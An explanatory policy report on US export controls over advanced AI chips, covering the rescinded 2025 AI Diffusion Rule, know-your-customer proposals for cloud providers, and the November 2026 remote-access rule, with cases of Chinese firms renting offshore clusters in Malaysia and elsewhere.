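The US government first tried to limit large-scale offshore training for Chinese companies almost two years before the remote-access rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could receive and restricted the training of very large models for Chinese customers. Smaller rentals would have stayed legal. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May.

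### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for advanced chips to every destination. It made exceptions based on where the chips were going and where the buyer had its headquarters.

The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and Norway, got the best terms. A company headquartered in one of these countries could generally keep buying chips for use in any of them without a license, once it certified that it would follow certain conditions. The strict existing policy stayed in place for China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.

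All other countries formed a middle group, which included Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. Non-Chinese companies in Malaysia had been able to buy unlimited chips without a license, so the rule would have been much stricter for them. But it would have relaxed controls on some other countries, such as the Emirates. Buyers there had needed a license for any quantity, as Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis note in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, and the rule would have let them buy small amounts without one.

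### How many chips could Malaysia have received?

A data center operator in Malaysia could have obtained chips under an ordinary license, through an exemption for small orders, or as a "validated end user", a company BIS had vetted in advance.

Ordinary licenses drew on a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its allocation and then refuse them. An H100 counts as about 15,800 TPP, so the allocation equaled about 50,000 H100s. It would cover only 19,750 Blackwell chips at 40,000 TPP each. Those chips would need about 40 megawatts, including cooling, while Patel and colleagues were tracking about 3,000 megawatts of data center capacity under construction in Malaysia. A government could get up to twice the allocation, 1.58 billion TPP, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips.

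The small-order exemption let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s or 670 Blackwell chips) without a license. These purchases did not count against the national allocation. Companies with Chinese parents could not use the exemption.

Validated end users could get far more. Companies from the allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could place at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside the allied countries, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so it could have placed up to about 350,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, seven times the country's basic allocation.

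A "national" validated end user could come from any country outside the embargoed group, but it needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to operate. Its limit in each country started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 and rose in steps to 5.06 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS set these limits to lag about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several national validated end users could operate in Malaysia, each with its own limit, and none of their chips would count against Malaysia's allocation.

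### What could operators do for Chinese customers?

The rule did not generally forbid operators to rent chips to Chinese companies. Its main restrictions applied to closed models (those whose parameters, or "weights", are unpublished) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS made these weights a controlled item for the first time, and would normally have refused a license to send them to a company headquartered outside the allied countries.

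This control also covered models trained abroad on American chips. If ByteDance had trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it would have needed a US license to copy the model to Beijing, and BIS would probably have denied one. BIS's 2009 opinion would not have helped ByteDance, since it protected only the cloud provider.

Operators also had to accept conditions in return for their chips:

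| How the operator got its chips | Limit on chips | Condition on renting to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| As an allied company, for use in an allied country | None | No access sufficient to train a controlled model |
| As a universal validated end user | 25% of its computing power outside the allied countries, 7% in any one country there | No training of a controlled model |
| As a national validated end user | 633 million TPP per country, rising to 5.06 billion | No training of a controlled model, and BIS receives a customer list |
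| With an ordinary license | What remains of the national allocation | Any conditions in the license |
| Under the small-order exemption | 26.9 million TPP a year | No specific condition |

Validated operators could therefore still rent chips to a Chinese company to run finished models or train smaller ones, but they would need BIS's permission to train a controlled model for that company.

The rule also added to BIS's list of "red flags", circumstances that should prompt a company to ask more questions before a deal. The new red flag applied when a cloud provider helped train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the allied countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, it had to apply for any required license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that failed to do this could be liable for helping the customer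 break the law.

BIS was mainly thinking of an American cloud company training a model in the United States for a foreign company's US subsidiary. A Chinese developer could still have rented chips inside the United States, but would have had difficulty transferring a very large closed model to China.

In January 2025 Chinese developers were working well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model come to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilization, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. But the threshold would soon have mattered, because 36,000 Blackwell chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month at the same utilization.

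### ByteDance's cluster under the rule

Under these limits, Aolani could not have built ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia with ordinary licenses. The cluster's 36,000 chips, at 40,000 TPP each, add up to 1.44 billion TPP, almost twice the basic allocation for all of Malaysia over three years.

A doubled allocation of 1.58 billion TPP would have been just large enough, leaving 140 million TPP, or 3,500 Blackwell chips, for everyone else in Malaysia who needed an ordinary license before the end of 2027. A government that had given Washington security assurances to get more chips would probably not have wanted one Chinese tenant to use nine-tenths of the allocation.

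Aolani could also have applied to become a national validated end user. The limit for these companies would have passed 1.44 billion TPP in the last quarter of 2025 and been 1.9 billion by March 2026, when the Journal reported the plan. Aolani would therefore have had room for the whole cluster without using any of Malaysia's allocation.

The vetting would have been harder to pass. Malaysia would have needed an arrangement with the United States, and Aolani would have had to meet strict security standards, avoid Chinese-made AI chips and advanced network equipment, and report most Chinese investments in the company and debts to Chinese lenders. It would also have had to name its current and potential customers when it applied, then list its customers every six months. Having a Chinese customer would not have automatically disqualified Aolani, but BIS would have known about ByteDance before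 approving the chips.

Smaller clusters could have gone ahead more easily. The roughly 2,300 GB200 chips that Indosat bought to serve INF Tech amount to about 92 million TPP. That is more than three times the annual limit for small orders, so Indosat would have needed a license. But the purchase would have used only about 12% of Indonesia's allocation, and BIS would normally have approved it unless too little of the allocation was left.

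Tencent's lease of about 100,000 chips from Oracle would have been harder to fit under the rule. If the chips were all H100s in one Southeast Asian country, Oracle would have needed about 1.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay within the 7% limit. Spreading the chips across several countries, as Oracle may have done, would lower that figure, but the 25% limit would still require at least 400,000. As a universal validated end user, Oracle would not have had to give BIS a regular customer list, so BIS might have known less about Tencent's lease than about ByteDance's much smaller cluster.

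### What the rule left open

Patel and colleagues called the small-order exemption a loophole because a smuggler could set up many companies and have each buy up to the limit. They noted that Huawei had used a complicated network of shell companies to get around other chip controls, and they expected the US government to be caught unprepared again.

Fifty-four companies could have bought 36,000 Blackwell chips in a year this way. They could not have been Chinese-owned, and they would have needed to appear independent, because all buyers with the same ultimate parent shared one limit. The scheme might have worked for smuggling, since the buyers could have sent small shipments to China separately. It would have been harder to hide if all 54 companies had installed their chips in the same Malaysian data center to train one model. The exemption's reporting requirements would also have given investigators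 a paper trail.

A larger loophole was that Chinese companies could still rent from American cloud providers. Patel and colleagues described this as a deliberate way to make Chinese developers depend on American providers, which the US government could later order to cut them off. If that was the aim, the rule would have moved some Chinese renting from Malaysian and Singaporean operators to companies like Microsoft and Google, without necessarily reducing the total.

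The rule also exempted published models. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the parameters of many of their models, so they could have brought a model trained abroad into China by publishing it. It is unclear from the text whether a validated operator could have trained a model above the threshold for a customer that promised to publish it later.

The threshold could also rise, because the control did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. A Chinese company that published a very strong model could therefore have helped exempt its own closed models from the control.

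Even without these exemptions, it would have been difficult to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Developers often train on text written by other models, and in some cases they would have had to count the operations used to produce that text too, which Patel and colleagues considered technically challenging at best. Both the developer and the cloud operator might have lacked an exact total, and a developer that wanted to stay below the limit would have had a reason to choose a low estimate.

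### The case for the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that companies could too easily avoid controls that covered only some countries. It cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries where exporters needed no license. A worldwide license requirement would have let BIS see where the chips went and who used them. BIS still lacked this information when it began its review of remote access in August 2026. Under the rule, national validated operators would already have been reporting who their customers were.

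BIS also wanted to limit large clusters without getting in the way of small buyers or most other trade. It thought this was possible because training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips in one place. The agency expected the rule to bring only about 800 additional filings. Supporters likewise argued that most orders were small enough to be exempt.

A purely national limit would not have prevented frontier-scale training at the time. A middle-group country that put its full allocation of 50,000 H100s at one site could have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations in about two months at 40% utilization. The limits would have become more restrictive later, because they were fixed until the end of 2027 while leading developers kept building larger clusters.

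Patel and colleagues thought the rule was justified if AI would soon decide whether the United States or China led the world, but shortsighted if AI took longer to affect the economy. They rejected the common objection that Huawei would use the restrictions to win customers abroad. They also thought total chip shipments might not fall much, because companies could build data centers in allied countries or rent computing power from American providers instead.

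Later events support the defenders' concern about large clusters in Southeast Asia. ByteDance and Tencent arranged access to such clusters, and BIS eventually imposed a license requirement on much of the region anyway. But the AI Diffusion Rule might not have kept Chinese companies from renting those clusters, because its limits for validated operators were generous.

### Objections and rescission

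Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as the government announced it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The company had an obvious commercial interest, since the rule limited its sales. The rule set its limits in TPP, so countries could buy fewer chips as the chips got faster. Patel and colleagues calculated that a country that could buy about 50,000 H100s could buy only 13,166 of Nvidia's later GB300s.

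The rule favored some American cloud companies over others. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft, Google and Amazon could meet the geographic limits, although Microsoft's plans in Malaysia came close to the 7% maximum. Oracle was already well over the limits and stood to lose the most. They called the result regulatory capture, meaning that the rule served the largest companies it was supposed to regulate. They also warned that cloud operators would have to monitor customers with large clusters, which would make it hard to keep those customers' work confidential.

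Many governments had reason to object as well. Singapore, which the United States trusts enough to sell F-35 fighter jets, was in the same group as Yemen. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that both industry and US allies protested. In countries like Malaysia, the rule would also have threatened data centers that developers had started building when chip imports were not limited.

On 13 May 2025, the new administration told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened companies, held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, who headed BIS, called the Biden administration's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".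 The new administration still wanted to keep the technology from US adversaries, and BIS promised in the same announcement to issue a warning about the use of American chips for Chinese AI models.

BIS had also promised "a much simpler rule", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, but set no date for it. The status of the old rule was unclear too, because the web version of the BIS press release "announced" a rescission, while the PDF version said that BIS had "initiated" one. Pillsbury recounts that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to look into the matter in November 2025. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that a year after the press release, the Commerce Department had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal or replace the rule.

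ByteDance's plan with Aolani and Tencent's lease from Oracle both became public before BIS issued any replacement.

On 19 November 2026, when it issued the remote-access rule, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the national allocations and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception that helps chip manufacturers move parts and finished chips between countries. BIS also kept the provision that extends US controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going. That provision lets BIS require a license for an Nvidia chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia.

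## What would know-your-customer rules ask of cloud providers?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require cloud providers to find out who rents their chips, who owns that customer, and sometimes what the customer computes. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required only some operators to submit regular customer lists, in return for permission to import chips. Banks have worked under much broader KYC rules for decades. In the United States, they must identify their customers and those customers' owners, examine risky customers more closely, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury.

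*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapted banking's know-your-customer (KYC) rules to computing power. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips, although Microsoft had already called for KYC checks in AI.

### Which customers would a provider check?

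Egan and Heim would exempt most customers from their proposed checks, which apply only once a customer's total use reaches a threshold. They suggest setting the threshold at the number of operations used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and only a handful of models were that large. OpenAI has not published the number of operations, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

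Providers can estimate this total without looking at a customer's code or data, because they bill by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off access. Most checks would probably come earlier, since a customer that wants thousands of linked chips usually has to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team.

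Some of the offshore clusters that Chinese companies have rented or planned to rent would reach this threshold very quickly. The times below assume 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 40% utilization:

| Customer and chips | 50% warning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer in Malaysia, about 2,400 chips, if H100s | 122 days | 244 days |
| INF Tech, about 2,300 GB200 | 50 days | 101 days |
| ByteDance, about 36,000 B200, planned | 3 days | 6 days |
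| Tencent, about 100,000 chips, if H100s | 3 days | 6 days |

The unnamed developer whose engineers carried 60 hard drives to Malaysia would not have triggered the first warning, because its run lasted three months at most.

The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as developers learn to train good models with less computing power or raise it as society gets better at managing the risks. Egan and Heim expected the computing power used for training to keep doubling every 6 to 12 months. A threshold that had kept pace since late 2023 would now be 8 to 64 times higher, and ByteDance's cluster would take between 51 days and more than a year to reach it. A threshold that high might suit a government that wants to watch only the world's most powerful models, but a government that wants to know whether Chinese developers are catching up would need a lower one.

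The total can also exceed what a customer uses for its final training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much computing power as the final run because of the experiments along the way. They mostly leave out inference, but a company that runs a popular chatbot also accumulates chip-hours. To keep such companies out of the scheme, a provider would have to distinguish inference from training.

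### What would it record and report?

For each customer above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, and the names of directors and senior managers. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it, and check the information against government registries. The customer would describe in general terms how it plans to use the chips. If the customer sublets them, the provider might have to look into the subtenants too.

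The provider would keep these records but report only customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs include presence on a US blacklist, close ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and large data transfers to or from such a country. A request for much more computing power than developers typically use for leading models could also count.

A reported customer would not necessarily lose access. Egan and Heim wanted a license requirement only for companies on the Entity List, and only above the threshold. ByteDance was not on that list when the press reported its Malaysian cluster, so an operator under this scheme could have told the government that ByteDance was using the chips and kept it as a customer.

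Egan and Heim preferred know-your-customer rules to a ban partly because a provider can withdraw computing power at any time. Once an exporter has sent a chip to China, nobody can recall it or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. But a cloud provider can see how much computing power each customer uses, and can limit it or close the account. The government could let a Chinese startup rent 100 chips but not 10,000, and change the limit later.

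Cutting off access works best before or during training, because the customer keeps any model it has already copied. The operator would have less than a week to stop a training run the size of GPT-4's on 36,000 B200s. It might also hesitate to act without an order. Nscale would have lost most of its revenue if it had closed ByteDance's account in 2025.

### US proposals since 2021

The first US plan for identifying cloud customers targeted hackers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify and record the identity of people who open accounts. The order covered any amount of rented computing infrastructure.

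In July 2023 Representative Jeff Jackson introduced a House bill that would have prohibited support for the remote use of export-controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed such a blanket ban, arguing that American cloud companies would lose customers while China built its own chips or found access elsewhere. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the 2021 order. American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. They would also have had to report those that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The duty to report AI training came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. Tan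 (2026) found in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Washington had still taken few steps to restrict cloud access as of May 2026. The proposed rule would not have covered Aolani's cluster for ByteDance, because Aolani is a Singapore company that rents out its own servers.

Congress has meanwhile tried to give BIS direct power over remote access. The U.S. House passed an early version of the bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), on 9 September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a revised version in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. AsiaOne reported that it was still awaiting Senate action on 12 November.

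The House bill defines remote access as any foreign person's access, through a network, to an item under US jurisdiction, according to the official summary on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. That would include a British bank as well as a Chinese developer. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced that December, covers only governments, companies and people connected to China and certain other countries. The Commerce Department would also have to find that the use of the item posed a serious risk, for example by training a model that makes it much easier to build biological weapons. The power to impose these controls would expire after ten years.

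Whether the Senate bill applies also depends on where the user is. It covers access only by users who are both outside the United States and somewhere "other than where the item is physically located". Read literally, it would not apply to ByteDance employees using Malaysian chips from an office in San Jose, or to Chinese engineers working inside the Malaysian data center.

The Senate bill does not itself impose KYC duties. Tan expects that if BIS used the new power, providers would have to verify that their customers were unrestricted or licensed. Either bill could also cover data centers in the United States, which BIS now has few ways to restrict because selling chips to an American company for domestic use is not an export.

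One KYC condition has been in force since 15 January 2026, though it concerns chips in China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter seeking case-by-case review for H200-class chips must send the bureau a description of the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures. These must keep out military users, blacklisted companies and anyone working on weapons of mass destruction. The exporter must also list the buyer's intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent company is in one of them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass models trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without the bureau's permission.

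For most of 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked more about the customers of an H200 data center in Shanghai than about those of a faster Blackwell cluster in Malaysia. That changed in November, when it began to require "robust due diligence" on the ownership of data center customers abroad.

### What can a provider see?

Cloud providers know which chips a customer uses and for how long, because they need this for billing. They also know how the chips are connected, since the customer usually specifies this in the order. They can see where payments and logins come from and how much data crosses the network.

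A provider can roughly estimate the number of operations from the chip-hours, but it may not know the chips' utilization. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest using a standard assumption or the chips' power consumption instead. The estimate could also be off by a factor of two if the provider assumes 16-bit numbers when the customer uses 8-bit ones.

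Providers have a much harder time telling what a job is for. Training and inference can both keep thousands of chips busy, and cloud contracts generally bar providers from looking at a customer's code or data. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. Egan and Heim thought the pattern of traffic between chips might help distinguish training from inference, but left this for further research. Even if this method works, traffic patterns could not show whether a model is for a shopping app or an intelligence agency.

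A cloud provider may not know who is using its chips. Tencent could rent out some of the chips it leases from Oracle through its own cloud division, and Oracle's contract would still be with Tencent. A data center operator like DayOne knows even less about what its customers compute, because they run their own servers. It can measure their electricity use, but it doesn't bill them for chip-hours.

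The unnamed developer in Malaysia would have been hard to catch with these signals. The tenant was a company in Kuala Lumpur, and the training data arrived in suitcases, so the provider would have seen no large transfer from China. Logins from Beijing could have exposed the developer, but Tan notes that users can hide their location with a virtual private network.

In this case, however, the data center already knew its customer's identity because it had itself asked for the Malaysian company. KYC rules would have had little effect on such a provider unless it feared a penalty.

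Banks were also slow to comply at first. Few followed the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, when US regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 fine in 1985.

### Which checks are feasible now?

Avellar and Grunewald examine ten ways to verify compliance with chip controls that could be ready in about a year. Four of them concern the buyer or user:

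| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC checks | Yes | Medium | Low |
| Independent audits of KYC checks | In similar forms | Medium | Low |
| Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | In similar forms | Low | Low |
| Audits of the computing power supplied to each customer | No | Medium | Moderate |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgments, since nobody has tested the methods against real evaders. A method rated "medium" gives meaningful assurance, but a sophisticated company could still get around it.

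High-risk chip buyers would face enhanced KYC checks. The exporter would collect details of the buyer's owners, subsidiaries, executives and data center addresses, use commercial software to search company records for links to restricted parties, and submit a signed form to BIS. These checks screen buyers before a sale, but they can't show who uses the chips a year later. The software may also miss a newly registered shell company's links if they aren't in its data.

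Auditors could then check whether exporters had done this properly, though BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting auditors. BIS could compare the forms with its license and shipping records to find large buyers without a form. The Commerce Department requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough, so they assign much of the work to private companies.

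Comparing a customer's stated use with its normal business would catch only careless evaders. A small biology laboratory that rents 10,000 chips would look odd, but a front company can describe itself as an AI developer.

Auditing computing power is the method closest to Egan and Heim's scheme. The provider adds up the operations each customer could have performed, compares the total with its billing records, and reports to BIS or an auditor twice a year. An audit could reveal that a customer had exceeded a limit, but often too late to stop the customer. In the six months between reports, ByteDance's planned cluster could complete more than 25 training runs the size of GPT-4's.

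The other six methods check where chips are. In one, a chip answers a signal from a trusted server nearby, and the delay shows how far the chip could be from the server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip must be within about 200 kilometers if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location check on exported chips.

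On-site inspectors can also check that chips have not moved, but reading labels is not enough. US prosecutors allege that people connected to Supermicro put genuine-looking serial numbers on fake servers after sending the real ones to China.

Location checks are useful against smuggling but reveal little about rentals, since rented chips stay where they are supposed to be.

### Cost and lost business

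Critics have good reason to worry about cost, since American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. But banks have to check millions of customers, while Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a few, mostly at large companies such as Microsoft and Google.

The checks should also be cheap compared with the contracts. Matching the computing power used to train GPT-4 would take about 14 million H100-hours, or about $22 million at $1.60 an hour, the price implied by Tencent's lease from Oracle. Even a $100,000 background check would add less than 0.5% to that cost.

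The reply is less convincing for smaller operators, which have become important since 2023, because a company like Aolani has much less money for compliance staff than Microsoft. Tan also points out that providers would have to do most of the user vetting, since BIS already struggles to police hardware exports. He suggests limiting strict checks to blacklisted companies and their affiliates, and auditing customers that use more than a certain amount of computing power.

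A second worry is that customers would move to providers with looser rules. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the United States acted alone. Chinese companies already rent mainly from non-American operators, and Oracle is the only American provider in the large offshore leases with a published chip count. A rule covering only American providers would therefore have missed most of the known clusters and given Tencent a reason to leave Oracle.

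Washington can require foreign operators to run know-your-customer checks as a condition of getting Nvidia chips. Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy and threaten to withhold chips only if that fails. They also propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering.

Tan warns that foreign data centers might respond by switching to Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers currently have few to export. Switching would also do little to help operators whose Chinese tenants came to them for Nvidia chips.

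### Privacy

AI developers have good reason to keep outsiders away from their code and training data, and may avoid a cloud provider that inspects them. Egan and Heim therefore propose relying on billing records and ownership documents, which the provider mostly has or can request without looking at the customer's work. They also suggest that customers could one day prove how they used the chips without revealing anything more.

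This protects privacy well if the rule depends only on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. It works less well if the rule also depends on purpose, as in the Senate bill's references to weapons and cyberattacks, because the provider would then have to trust the customer's description or look more closely at its work. The Senate bill leaves this problem to a later report, in which the Commerce Department would recommend ways to maximize privacy and reduce compliance costs.

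### Shell companies and split orders

Hidden ownership is the hardest problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement to disclose company owners, due to begin in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. But the requirement was meant to cover companies registered in the United States, so it would not have revealed who was behind the tenant in Kuala Lumpur. Egan and Heim also suggested government spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers. An employee of the Malaysian data center, for example, might have known about the request to change the tenant's name.

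A customer could also divide its work among several providers. If a developer spread 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP evenly over three providers, none would reach even the 50% warning. Banks have the same problem with "structuring", in which people break up large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

Training one model at three sites at once would be slow, but a developer could use the sites in turn, for example by training for a month with the first provider, then copying the parameters to the second and continuing there. Providers could detect this by comparing customer lists, using private set intersection to find shared customers without revealing the others. If the developer used a different shell company each time, the lists would show no match unless each provider had found the real owner. US antitrust law may also restrict such cooperation between competitors, so Egan and Heim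 want official guidance on what it allows.

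## What does the remote-access rule of November 2026 require?

The remote-access rule creates two license requirements. One applies to advanced chips that will serve large Chinese customers from a data center abroad. The other applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The rule gives cloud operators outside the United States a strong reason to run know-your-customer checks, because they may need a license to buy chips, or to keep using the ones they have, depending on who rents them.

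BIS released the 132-page rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before the public comments on it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterward.

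The rule uses "SI" where most people would write "AI". According to a footnote, Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", replaced the older term with the new one. In October 2026, the State Department ordered the same wording in all its official communications, according to Nextgov/FCW. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an ordinary AI chip such as an H100, and the rule isn't limited to models that surpass human ability.

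### Which chips need a license?

The main new provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a company to get a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will give a Chinese company a "significant volume of computing power". "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The headquarters test is the same as for chip sales, so the rule also covers customers from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

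The provision applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data center can be in any foreign country, although Johnson's article places the affected data centers in the embargoed countries themselves. For example, an operator in Norway is covered if it serves ByteDance on a large scale, but an operator in Malaysia that serves only Malaysian banks is not.

The rule also covers servers that contain the chips, along with related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. It doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. Under the EAR, a foreign-made product is normally exempt from US control if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. Companies can't use that exemption here, so building an Nvidia chip into a server in another country doesn't take the chip outside the rule.

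Unlike BIS's policy statement of May 2025, the provision covers running models as well as training them, and it applies to civilian uses. An operator may now need a license to host a shopping chatbot for Alibaba if the chatbot uses enough chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these license applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. The bureau could, for example, approve a chatbot service in Malaysia and refuse a training cluster of the same size nearby. By contrast, it normally presumes it will refuse licenses to export the most advanced chips to China itself.

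### How much is 12 million TPP?

Dividing the threshold by the TPP of a single chip gives the number of chips a Chinese customer can use without a license:

- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each
- GB200 generation: 12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips, or a little over four racks

Four full racks hold 288 chips, just under the limit, so a customer crosses it with the fifth rack. For Nvidia's GB300, which counts for about 60,000 TPP, the limit is 200 chips, or less than three racks. The threshold is fixed, so it will allow fewer chips with each faster generation.

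A developer can still do useful work below the limit. At 40% utilization, 12 million TPP supplies about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which takes roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would take about five months. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take a little over two years, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could, at best, halve these times.

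The known offshore clusters are all well above the threshold:

| Customer and chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing technology company in Malaysia, 200 servers, if they hold H100s | 25 million | 2 |
| Unnamed developer in Malaysia, about 2,400 chips, if H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia, about 2,300 GB200 | 92 million | 8 |
| ByteDance in Norway, 2,304 B200 | 92 million | 8 |
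| Tencent in Indonesia, about 6,000 GB300, planned | 360 million | 30 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, about 36,000 B200, planned | 1.44 billion | 120 |
| Tencent with Oracle, about 100,000 chips, if H100s at linked sites | 1.58 billion | 132 |

The rule limits computing speed, measured in TPP, whereas Egan and Heim proposed checks based on the total number of operations, which even a slow job eventually reaches. A tenant with 11 million TPP can therefore compute for years without a license, while a tenant that rents 1,000 Blackwell chips for one week seems to need one. The developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia in their suitcases would have exceeded the rule's limit, although its run was too small to trigger the checks that Egan and Heim proposed.

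### What counts toward the total?

Morrison Foerster and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* both describe the threshold as a limit on the computing power that Chinese customers receive, not on the size of the data center. An operator with 50,000 chips that rents 100 of them to a Chinese startup would stay below the threshold.

It is less clear whether each Chinese customer has its own limit. If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 40 Blackwell chips in the same building, each has 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 16 million. Wiley's lawyers refer to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean one customer at a time, while Morrison Foerster refers to access for "companies". A cautious operator would add up all its Chinese customers' computing power. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding among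 the main points companies should consider raising in comments to BIS.

BIS calculates the total across "linked data centers", meaning sites on a common network that pool their resources, shift work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they function as one. If three Malaysian data centers each gave ByteDance access to 200 Blackwell chips, each would supply 8 million TPP, and the total would be 24 million if they were linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

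A customer might try to avoid the threshold by renting from many unconnected operators. ByteDance would need 120 operators with 300 chips each to match its planned Malaysian cluster. That might work for inference, but it would be a poor way to train one large model, and sites with fast enough connections for such training would probably count as linked. Moving a training run to a new operator every month would evade a limit on total operations, but it wouldn't help here because the developer would still have only 300 chips at any one time.

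The rule also covers access through intermediaries, because it applies to "direct or indirect" access and to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. Tencent's reported use of Datasection's chips through an intermediary would now need a license if the supplier knew, or should have realized, that Tencent was the user.

### What does a supplier have to know?

An exporter violates section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. For example, if Nvidia shipped 10,000 Blackwell chips to Aolani in Malaysia after the Wall Street Journal's March 2026 report, it could not plausibly claim to be unaware that ByteDance might use them.

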